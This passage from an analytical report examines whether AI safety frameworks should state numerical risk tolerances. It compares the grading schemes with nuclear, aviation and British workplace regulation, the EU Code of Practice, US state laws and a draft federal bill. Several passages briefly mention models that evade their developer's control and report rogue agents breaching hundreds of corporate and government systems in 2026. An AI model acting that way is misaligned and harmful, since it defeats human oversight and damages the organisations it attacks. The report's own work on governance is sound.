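The direct check helps when risk rises for reasons outside the model. The hypothetical water-supply developer allowed the release of a weaker model without safeguards because, with ten groups of attackers a year, the risk was 0.05%, below the 0.1% limit. If a hundred groups a year attempted attacks, the same model would carry a risk of 0.5% a year, five times the limit, but it would not trigger the capability threshold.

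Later work has kept this division. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of expected harm to work out where capability thresholds should be, but specifies that the calculation does not determine release decisions.

A company that followed this advice could lose marks with Stelling and colleagues, whose graders mark down discretionary wording such as "We will consider this limit alongside other factors". Graders have to choose whether to reward a firm promise that the company cannot yet verify or an honest account of how loosely the limit constrains its decisions.

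### Silent choices and outside scrutiny

Stelling and colleagues want an explicit tolerance mainly because companies otherwise set one silently. Any choice of safeguards leaves some risk, so a company that picks its safeguards without naming an acceptable level of risk has still settled on one. Outsiders can hardly criticise that choice because they cannot see it.

The premises seem right, but they support publishing risk estimates at least as strongly as publishing a limit. Suppose the invented developer published its 97% safeguard standard and its estimates of how many attackers there are and how likely they are to succeed, but no tolerance. Anyone could multiply the figures and find that the company is willing to accept a risk of about 0.06% a year. If it instead published the 0.1% tolerance and kept the estimates private, readers would know the company's limit but couldn't tell whether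 it had stayed within it.

A published limit helps critics identify where they disagree with a company. One critic might find the company's filters too weak because she expects a hundred groups to attack, and another because he would not accept even a 0.01% risk. If the company has published a limit, the first critic can challenge its risk estimate and the second can challenge the limit. Otherwise, both would argue about whether the filters are "adequate" and might not notice that their objections differ.

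Outsiders could also check release decisions against a published limit if they had a risk estimate for each model and some way of examining that estimate. The check could have legal consequences. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A violation would presumably be easier to show if a company had released a model with an estimated risk above its published limit than if it had promised "appropriate" safeguards.

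### Weakening that people can see

Stelling and colleagues also value a stated tolerance because it makes later weakening visible. Some revisions of frameworks have made commitments vaguer or weaker without clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. If a company changes its stated limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, anyone can see that it now accepts ten times the risk, but without a stated limit the same change might look like a technical revision to a test.

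Comparing versions of a safety framework can reveal weakening even without numbers. Anterola and colleagues report that version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described a cyberattack capability but put off setting a threshold for it, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. The comparison did not show how much more risk, if any, the company was now willing to accept, and a number would have helped with that.

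A developer can also weaken other parts of its framework without changing its risk limit. The invented developer could keep its 0.1% limit and revise the chance of a successful attack from 1 in 500 to 1 in 2,000. The risk without safeguards would fall from 2% to 0.5% a year, so the safeguards would have to stop only 80% of attempts instead of 95%. The revision might be honest, or it might be the motivated estimate that Koessler and colleagues worry about. A reader who looked only at the limit would not notice the change.

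Companies that measure marginal risk can also loosen their standards by moving the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company compares its model with a recent state of the world and total risk climbs undetected. A stated tolerance reveals loosened standards only if the company also publishes its baseline and estimates and explains changes to them.

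### Safeguards without a target

The argument from calibration has three steps:

1. Safeguards are adequate if the risk that remains is low enough.
2. "Low enough" means below some level.
3. A company that has not chosen a level therefore cannot tell whether its safeguards are adequate.

The second step can be challenged because other stopping rules exist. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle, a company keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries use this rule only below an upper limit, and that critics find it vague. A company could also match its competitors' safeguards, but if a competitor weakened its own, the company would have reason to follow. Anterola and colleagues expect that kind of pressure wherever thresholds are hard to compare. So the argument shows that a company needs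 some stopping rule, though not necessarily a tolerance. A tolerance does have an advantage over these two rules, because it refers to the harm itself, not to the cost of safeguards or the conduct of rivals.

Ziosi and colleagues argue that the current practice of using capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because nothing ties them directly to a concrete harm. They list defining acceptance criteria that are "meaningfully tied to harms" as an open problem. A number provides such a tie, but a well-described scenario might too, which matters for graders who want to give credit for something less than a probability.

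### Uncertain probabilities and false precision

Enforcing a limit on risk requires a trustworthy estimate of that risk, and sceptics argue that none exists for harms that have never happened. If they are right, the limit is unenforceable, and a figure such as 1 in 1,000 makes a guess look like a measurement.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reposted in 2026) makes this argument about the risk of human extinction. Forecasters can't extrapolate from similar events, as car insurers do, because extinction by AI has none. They also can't deduce a probability from a trusted theory, which partly works for asteroids, because no such theory of AI exists. They are left with personal judgement, and the writers think that expressing it in numbers puts a "facade of quantification" over intuition.

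Published estimates conflict. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Harford also describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2050. Extinction within a decade would include those billion deaths, so the two estimates cannot both be right. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist Harford quotes, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

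However, frameworks mostly cover catastrophes far smaller than extinction, and AI as Normal Technology does not object to forecasting in general. The evidence also varies by type of risk. Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected harm from an attack route by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. For cyberattacks, they could start from an estimate of $500 billion in global damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, but their figures for attack numbers and success rates are their own illustrative values. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any quantitative threshold. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for biology, at least for now, than for cyberattacks.

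People can also test forecasts of smaller harms. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook covers losses from a billion pounds or a thousand lives upwards, and Harford observes that people can see whether the smaller losses happen and may learn something about the larger ones. A good record of forecasting smaller losses would be only weak evidence about forecasts of very large ones, since the causes may differ.

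The charge of false precision applies more to estimates than to limits. A tolerance is a decision, and it can be exact even when measurements of the risk are poor, much as a speed limit is exact in a car with a bad speedometer. If the invented developer's estimate of 1 in 500 per attempt could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the risk without safeguards would lie between 0.2% and about 18% a year, which breaches the 0.1% limit even at the low end. With safeguards that stop 97% of attempts, the range is 0.006% to 0.6%, so the developer cannot tell whether it meets the limit. The limit is still usable, but because the estimate is uncertain, the developer would need stricter safeguards, which stop at least 99.5% of attempts, to be confident of meeting it.

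A company that states no risk tolerance but judges a 97% standard adequate is still relying on some view of how many people will attack and how often they will succeed, even if it never wrote that view down.

### Cheap talk and loose limits

A numerical limit is easy to write. If a company can add one to its framework without changing its tests, safeguards or release decisions, readers learn little about safety from a mark for the limit, and awarding that mark may encourage companies to spend their effort on drafting. The invented Framework A had this fault because its safeguards did not meet the limit it stated.

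Part of this objection applies to any grading of documents, because a company can also describe filters that it never builds. But describing filters takes at least some work, whereas one sentence about tolerance can earn seven points in Stelling and colleagues' scheme. Defenders can reply that a company that publishes a limit will have to delay a release or explain itself if an estimate later exceeds that limit. That reply works only if the company also publishes its estimates, because otherwise it runs little risk of embarrassment.

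Graders could account for this by multiplying the score for stating a tolerance by the score for showing that the company meets it. Framework A's exact draft had no such demonstration, so it would lose all seven points and fall from 44.2 to 37.2, behind Framework B's 38.8. If Framework B then added the missing sentence, it would gain 3.5 points, because its reasoning had earned half marks. This change would put the safer framework ahead while still giving credit for stating a limit.

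Loose limits would still earn nearly the same marks as strict ones. One defence is that the marks reward disclosure, and readers can be appalled by a limit that allows a 1 in 10 yearly chance of disaster only if the company publishes it. This is reasonable for readers who open the document, but someone who sees only the total score, such as a busy official, would not learn how much risk the company accepts and might take the score as a sign of safety.

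Graders need a standard of their own to distinguish a loose limit from a strict one. Anterola and colleagues' idea of a common minimum might eventually provide one. All companies would have to meet it, any company could adopt a stricter rule, and outsiders would measure them all with the same procedure. A grader could then give no marks for a limit looser than the minimum. But Anterola and colleagues' cyber figures are illustrative and they have no figure for biology, so for now graders would have to choose their own cut-off.

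### Who may set the level

People outside the company would suffer most of the harm, and they have not agreed to the company's limit on it. On this view, a company has no right to decide how many deaths are tolerable, and graders who give it marks for doing so are endorsing a decision that others should make.

Kasirzadeh (2024) raises the issue in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, which critiques the first version of Anthropic's policy. She treats the policy as an instrument for measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. Test scores and adversarial testing results are the observable signs, and the model's safety level is the reading. The instrument needs to be valid, meaning that the reading reflects the real risk, and reliable, meaning that different evaluators get the same reading.

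Anthropic had given thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model, as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh objects that these figures lack a rigorous justification. Choosing between a threshold of 10,000 deaths and one of 100,000 is, in her view, a question of who has the authority to define the value of human life. She also warns that interested parties could manipulate the figures, for instance by arguing for a higher death threshold to put their system in a lower risk class. The definition may also miss harms, because several models could each stay below the threshold but together exceed it.

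She criticizes a severity definition, but her objections apply more strongly to a numerical tolerance, which also needs a justified probability. She proposes international working groups of ethicists, economists, AI researchers and policymakers to justify the numbers and consider how often to review them. She does not conclude that companies should drop the numbers.

Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and want the limits to come from "ideally regulators, but at least companies". They acknowledge that setting a limit is hard, since it involves putting a value on human lives and deciding how much caution uncertainty calls for. But they argue that companies already make this choice implicitly each time they release a model, so declining to state a limit leaves the decision with companies and gives the public no figure to dispute.

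This is a good reply to the claim that companies should stay silent, but a weaker defence of giving them marks for stating a tolerance. If several companies published limits near 1 in 1,000, a regulator might come to treat that as the normal figure, even though the companies had chosen it themselves. A company could avoid this by publishing its risk estimates and letting others judge whether the risk is acceptable. It would be more open than most companies but would earn no marks under the criteria for stating a tolerance.

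AI as Normal Technology argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to justify it. It does not object to companies using such forecasts privately. But releasing a dangerous model is hardly a private decision when strangers bear the risk, so the demand for justification seems to apply to companies as well. Graders who agreed would give more credit for the reasons behind a limit than for the limit itself.

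### Grading when "acceptable" has no definition

When a framework leaves "acceptable" undefined, graders who use the rubric by Alaga and colleagues have to supply a standard. They could adopt whatever level of risk the company's safeguards imply, but that is circular, because every framework would then pass. They could also borrow a limit from another industry or choose their own. Alaga and colleagues admit that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that scores may be inconsistent, and that the judgement involved may limit how many people can grade credibly.

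*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The word "acceptable" is not that specific. To illustrate, three invented graders each estimate the yearly chance that a framework would allow an event that kills 1,000 people, and each has a personal limit on that chance. The last column shows their verdicts if the company had stated a limit of 1 in 10,000.

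| Grader | Estimated risk | Personal limit | Verdict by personal limit | Verdict by stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Acceptable | Twice the limit |
| Ben | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 times too high | Twice the limit |
| Chloe | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Twice too high | Acceptable |

Chloe thinks the framework is ten times safer than Ana does, but only Chloe objects. If the framework states a limit, Ana and Ben agree, and Chloe disagrees with them only about the size of the risk, which they could investigate together.

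But the stated limit only lets graders judge whether the company meets its own standard. Ben still thinks 1 in 10,000 is far too high, and a grade based on the company's limit would hide his view. A survey could ask graders separately for their risk estimate and their personal limit, and publish both. A Delphi study might bring the grades closer together, though Alaga and colleagues caution that participants may move towards the views of prominent experts rather than the best arguments. On a question of values, such movement would be even weaker evidence of who was right.

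### Positions in between

A grader who finds numbers premature could mark the reasoning behind a tolerance stated in words. For example, a company might write that its models must never let people without specialist training shut down a city's water supply. The grader would then look for an account of who might try, which steps they would need help with, and why the safeguards would stop them. Alaga and colleagues' indicators on causal pathways and rationales are already a step towards this kind of grading. In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, writers who distrust precise claims about catastrophe also call for careful scrutiny of the pathways and assumptions behind them.

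Koessler and colleagues' guidance on setting limits suggests that a company should explain how it weighed the harms against the benefits, how much it considered the cost of safeguards, and how cautious it was about uncertainty. It should also define the limit's scope, since a limit on harm within twelve months, for instance, would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. A grader can check for these explanations without endorsing the level of risk the company chose, but a well-argued case for a reckless limit would still score well.

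Graders could also ask for different things in different domains. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm for cyberattacks, a list of missing evidence for biology, and a measure of speed for AI systems that automate AI research. For that last risk, an evaluator would measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. Stelling and colleagues give credit for a number for biological weapons just as they do for cyberattacks, although nobody could yet check the biological number with much confidence.

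*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which draws on five safety-critical industries, recommends combining probabilistic elements with deterministic ones, which apply regardless of probability. For example, a company might list the worst attacks it can think of and show that its safeguards would withstand each one, without estimating how likely any of them is. Alaga and colleagues include this kind of stress test among their indicators. Such a list does not cover attacks that nobody thought of, and the company would still need at least a rough sense of probability to decide which attacks are too far-fetched to include.

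Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle at the highest levels of capability until evaluation methods improve. The company would have to demonstrate safety before scaling up or deploying a model, place models in a stricter class even when their estimated risk was lower, and release them in small stages. A grader could grade all of this without asking for a probability. The company would still have to decide how strong a demonstration of safety must be, and the more openly it stated that standard, the closer it would come to stating a risk tolerance.

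## How other industries and the law set acceptable risk

SaferAI judges AI companies by the practices of industries that have managed rare disasters for decades. Regulators of nuclear power, civil aircraft and British workplaces publish numbers for acceptable risk. In all three cases, however, the regulator, not the company, chose the number and put it in guidance or policy. The legal duty that accompanies it contains no number.

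### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of the public, which Congress left undefined. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how regulators came to supplement this standard with a number. In 1956 the NRC's predecessor told Congress that a reactor's design should reduce the probability of accidents to "an acceptable minimum", but nobody could yet calculate that probability. Engineers designed plants to withstand severe hypothetical accidents, and regulators accepted the remaining risk without quantifying it.

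In 1973 the regulator's staff suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), although the industry had no method for estimating such a figure until the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's expert advisory committee recommended that the agency adopt quantitative goals. The committee conceded that engineering judgement would often be the only basis for a decision, but thought that goals would give this judgement a benchmark.

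The committee's 1980 trial proposal covered dangerous states of the reactor, the risk to the people most exposed, and total deaths. For each, it set an upper limit that a plant must not exceed and a lower goal. The committee drew on a comparison with coal, whose pollution it estimated would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it set the upper limit at 10 delayed cancer deaths and the goal at fewer than two.

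The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a final policy in 1986. The policy's main objective is that a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the objective came to about 5 in 10 million a year. A similar objective covers cancer.

The better-known benchmark, a core-damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is subsidiary to these objectives. Core damage need not hurt anyone if the containment building holds, but its frequency is much easier to estimate than deaths among people living nearby. Core-damage frequency therefore plays the same role as a key risk indicator in Campos and colleagues' scheme, except that the NRC has also published the limit on harm that the indicator stands for.

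Operators estimate the frequency of core damage with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, trace the equipment failures that would turn each event into core damage, and combine the failure rates. The NRC endorses an engineering standard for these assessments. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 also limits how much risk a change to a plant can add. The NRC will consider a change that adds less than 1 in a million to the yearly frequency even if the operator has not calculated the total. If the change adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must show that the total stays below 1 in 10,000. The guide therefore limits marginal risk and, for these larger changes, also caps total risk, which keeps a series of them from adding up unnoticed.

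Critics have long doubted the estimates. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar, then revised that to twice as likely. The historical record cannot settle such disputes, because American power reactors have had only one core-melt accident at a large plant, Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. That is compatible with a true frequency several times above or below the benchmark.

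The goals are set out in a policy statement, not a regulation, and a plant that misses one does not automatically have to close. The policy mainly affected how the NRC analysed new requirements, including upgrades to existing plants. In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough", according to a letter published by the NRC (1998), but the policy statement does not include that instruction. The objectives are also annual averages, so they can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as certain maintenance states, according to the same letter.

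### Civil aircraft

American and European rules for large aircraft require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic condition is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. In guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart interpret "extremely improbable" as about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

The European guidance gives the derivation. Past records showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and system failures accounted for about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave all system failures together a budget of 1 in 10 million per hour. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the budget equally:

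1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

If a thousand aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring at least once.

The manufacturer shows compliance to the regulator before the aircraft enters service. Its engineers classify each failure by severity, build fault trees that trace how component failures could combine, and use failure rates from tests and past service. The rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

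Software is an exception because engineers have no trusted way to estimate the probability that a design error remains in a program after testing. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore sets no failure rate for code and instead requires stricter development and checking for more critical functions. Safety assessments can also be wrong about people. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter a malfunction of its automatic trim system. Two crashes involving this malfunction killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

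### Tolerable risk in Britain

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issue guidance on tolerable risk for public discussion. HSE published the guidance, including its limits, in 1988, and in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) it applied the same approach to workplaces in general.

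The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for most workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It also sets a limit for major industrial sites, where the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year.

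HSE drew on accident statistics to set its limits for individuals, because they showed what risks the most dangerous occupations already carried. Its limit for disasters relied more on judgement and used a study of the petrochemical sites at Canvey Island in Essex as a reference. HSE presents all these figures as guidelines to apply with common sense.

The law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", even if it is already under a limit. An employer who refuses a safety measure has to prove that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, a test that comes from a 1949 court ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances must also submit a safety report to the regulator.

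In a hypothetical example of this duty, a chemical plant has an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, which is half the limit. A new barrier would halve that chance for 20 years, preventing 50 × 1/20,000 × 20 = 0.05 deaths on average. If each death prevented is worth £2 million, the benefit is £100,000. If the inspector considers a cost above ten times the benefit grossly disproportionate, the plant must install the barrier unless it costs more than about £1 million. The multiple is a matter of judgement, so inspectors could choose different ones.

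HSE's disaster limit suggests how Stelling and colleagues' criterion on accepting more risk than other industries might apply. The invented Framework A allowed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That is five times the frequency HSE allows for an event with a twentieth as many deaths. The comparison is rough, because HSE's limit applies to a single site and an AI company's limit covers its models' effects everywhere, but a company with Framework A's limit would still have a lot to justify.

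### Where the comparison with frontier AI holds and where it fails

Frontier AI today resembles nuclear power before 1975 more than nuclear power now. Regulators then accepted a residual risk that nobody had quantified, as AI companies do when they release a model. The advisory committee recommended goals while acknowledging large uncertainties, which weakens the claim that a limit must wait for good estimates. But the nuclear case gives no precedent for enforcing a numerical limit at that stage.

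Aircraft regulators could start from an accident rate, but AI has no record of the disasters that frameworks are meant to prevent. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that incident reports from the leading laboratories show no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths. Smaller incidents are accumulating, however. Rogue agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026, according to the introduction to an interview in the Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Such incidents could inform estimates of cyberattack risk, much as near misses inform nuclear regulators. Stephen Casper, the computer scientist interviewed, sees more uncertainty about biological and chemical terrorism, where there is less open research and no major incident has occurred so far.

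The mechanisms of failure also differ. A pump's failure rate this year is a good guide to next year's, but attackers look for ways around a filter, so the share of test attacks that a safeguard stops may fall after release. The NRC's 1986 policy on nuclear safety goals excluded sabotage because the agency saw no basis for measuring its risk. Much of what AI frameworks cover is deliberate misuse, which belongs to the same category. The risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions resembles a design error in software, for which aviation requires no failure probability.

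Nuclear plants and aircraft also have natural units of exposure, the reactor-year and the flight hour. An AI company could measure exposure in models, users or years, and the same limit would mean something different in each case.

In all three industries, an outside regulator sets the acceptable level of risk and checks the evidence, whereas no regulator has set a level for frontier AI. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) adds food and medicines to the sectors where independent bodies set the risk tolerance. These precedents support the objection, discussed in the previous section, that companies lack the standing to set it themselves.

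Norwegian offshore oil is probably the nearest precedent for a company setting its own numerical risk tolerance. Norway's regulations require each operator to set acceptance criteria for major accidents, covering its workers, other people and pollution. But a regulator can inspect the criteria and the analysis, and the regulations add some numerical requirements of their own. A maturity scheme that rewards an AI company for publishing a tolerance copies the form of this practice but lacks the regulator that makes the number matter.

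### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Commitment 4 of its Safety and Security chapter concerns the acceptance of risk.

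Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must describe and justify how it will decide whether the risks from its model are acceptable. For each risk it has identified, it must define risk tiers that meet these conditions:

- The tiers refer to model capabilities. They may also include the model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other suitable metrics.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not reached.

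A signatory may use other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk, except for the four risks the Code names for all signatories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also explain how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that both are acceptable.

The signatory must also apply a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and allows for three sources of error: changes in the risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment; flaws in the assessment, such as tests that miss some of what a model can do; and safeguards that people circumvent or disable. The Code does not specify the size of the margin. The invented developer's 97% standard includes a margin of two percentage points, but a signatory would have to show that this covers all three sources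 of error.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably soon become so, it must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and assess the risks again.

The Code thus requires acceptance criteria but does not require companies to state a risk tolerance as a severity and probability. Elsewhere it requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate in words, such as "moderate". A company could call a risk "moderate", call "moderate" acceptable, and formally comply with Measure 4.1. Whether this met the measure's purpose would depend on the company's justification, and so on how strictly the Commission's AI Office judged it. The invented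 Framework B, with its capability threshold, tested safeguards and threat model, could probably comply without stating a number.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company may therefore have given the AI Office a fuller account of acceptable risk than its public framework contains.

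The public frameworks mostly use capability thresholds as their criteria. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk-management standards. They found that companies often did not explain why they chose their thresholds or how test results correspond to severity and likelihood. Measure 4.1 requires a justification on these points. The memo recommends that future standards tie thresholds explicitly to severity and likelihood, and clarify how a company weighs the remaining risk against expected benefits, if the company does so at all. It dates from October 2025, two months after the AI Act's duties on these models took effect, so it does not cover how companies responded after the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

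### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's control.

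SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and review whether those safeguards are adequate before release. They do not have to state what probability of catastrophe they would accept. By this report's definitions, the law requires capability thresholds and supplies its own definition of severity, but does not require a risk tolerance. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only "material" risks, which excludes trivial ones, and a court might have to decide what counts as trivial.

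California's 50-person figure is close to the one in HSE's disaster limit, but only HSE attached a frequency to it, 1 in 5,000 a year.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a limit on risk. It prohibited the release of a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This would have set a qualitative risk tolerance and left the courts to decide what was unreasonable. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, dropped the prohibition and largely follows California's approach.

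The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the other two state measures. Its paper *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among them on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. The consensus it describes includes no limit on probability, so SB 315 probably lacks one as the other two do, although the summary does not go through the bill's definitions.

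The draft Great American AI Act, an earlier federal proposal, largely adopts the states' definition of catastrophic risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The research paper that Casper discusses in the Harvard Gazette uses the same figures to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. Agreement on severity makes frameworks easier to compare, but it does not address likelihood.

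### The draft federal bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework from June (Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

Anthropic's June document (2026) recommends that developers publish a safety framework that states, at minimum, which models it covers, how the company evaluates each risk, which officer is accountable, and how the company revises the framework. These minimum contents do not include a risk tolerance. The document also calls for a report every six months that assesses the risk remaining after safeguards, with enough public information for readers to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. These reports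 would meet much of the demand for published estimates, but readers would have to judge whether the level was acceptable.

One enforcement option in Anthropic's proposal is action against a company when the company's own assessment or an independent evaluation finds a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite active safeguards. This is a limit on residual risk, but the proposal does not quantify "significant."

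The draft bill has a narrower test. CNA reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

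"Imminent" concerns timing more than likelihood. Suppose the invented developer released its more capable model without safeguards, with a 2% chance each year of a water-supply attack that kills 1,000 people. The attack would be foreseeable, and its annual probability would be a hundred times the frequency at which HSE considers an accident with 50 deaths intolerable. But if no particular attack was expected soon, a judge might well find that nothing was imminent. With a numerical limit, the judge would not have to decide whether the harm was imminent, but there would be a dispute about whether the 2% estimate was right.

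| Text | Severity | Words on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, with no common figure | "Acceptable", by criteria that the company justifies |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" |
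| Anthropic's June proposal, for blocking a model | Catastrophic harm, defined in line with SB 53 | "Significant" |
| Draft federal bill, for blocking a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Foreseeable and imminent |

Outside evaluators would have to apply the bill's test too, and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports the criticism that the draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the company they assess. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. An undefined standard would make that easier, since an evaluator could interpret "imminent" leniently without misreporting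 any test results. Anthropic's June document had warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that the government explore licensing.

Critics of Anthropic's draft bill prefer the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July to establish federal oversight of frontier AI. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the *FRONTIER Act*. On 20 October Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, which the company admitted was "not precise enough". The announced revision did not cover the test for blocking a model. In early November Baker Botts still described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

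### Surveys of acceptable risk

The laws do not specify an acceptable level of risk, and no one seems to have published a survey asking the public or experts what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Forecasts of extinction, such as those Harford quotes, are estimates of how likely it is, and someone who puts the chance at 10% may think that even 0.001% would be too much.

Newman and colleagues cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures for reducing systemic risks from general-purpose AI. Some respondents commented that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them. The article gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the questions. The findings support having thresholds, and perhaps having outsiders set them, but they do not show where experts would put the limit.

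A survey that did ask would need careful wording. The question "What yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people would you accept?" doesn't specify whether the chance applies to one model or the whole industry, what benefits come with it, or how likely such an attack is without AI. Many people would answer "none", which no company that releases a capable model can promise. Researchers could instead ask people to choose between pairs of options, such as a slower release with a 1 in 100,000 chance and an earlier one with a 1 in 10,000 chance, and infer the limit they would accept. The answers would give a company some basis for the public consultation that Stelling and colleagues reward, and graders a figure to compare with the company's own.

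## What graders found when they scored published frameworks

None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed gives a numerical probability of harm that the company would accept, whether it describes the harm in figures or in words. Graders therefore have no company limit to compare with one the public would accept.

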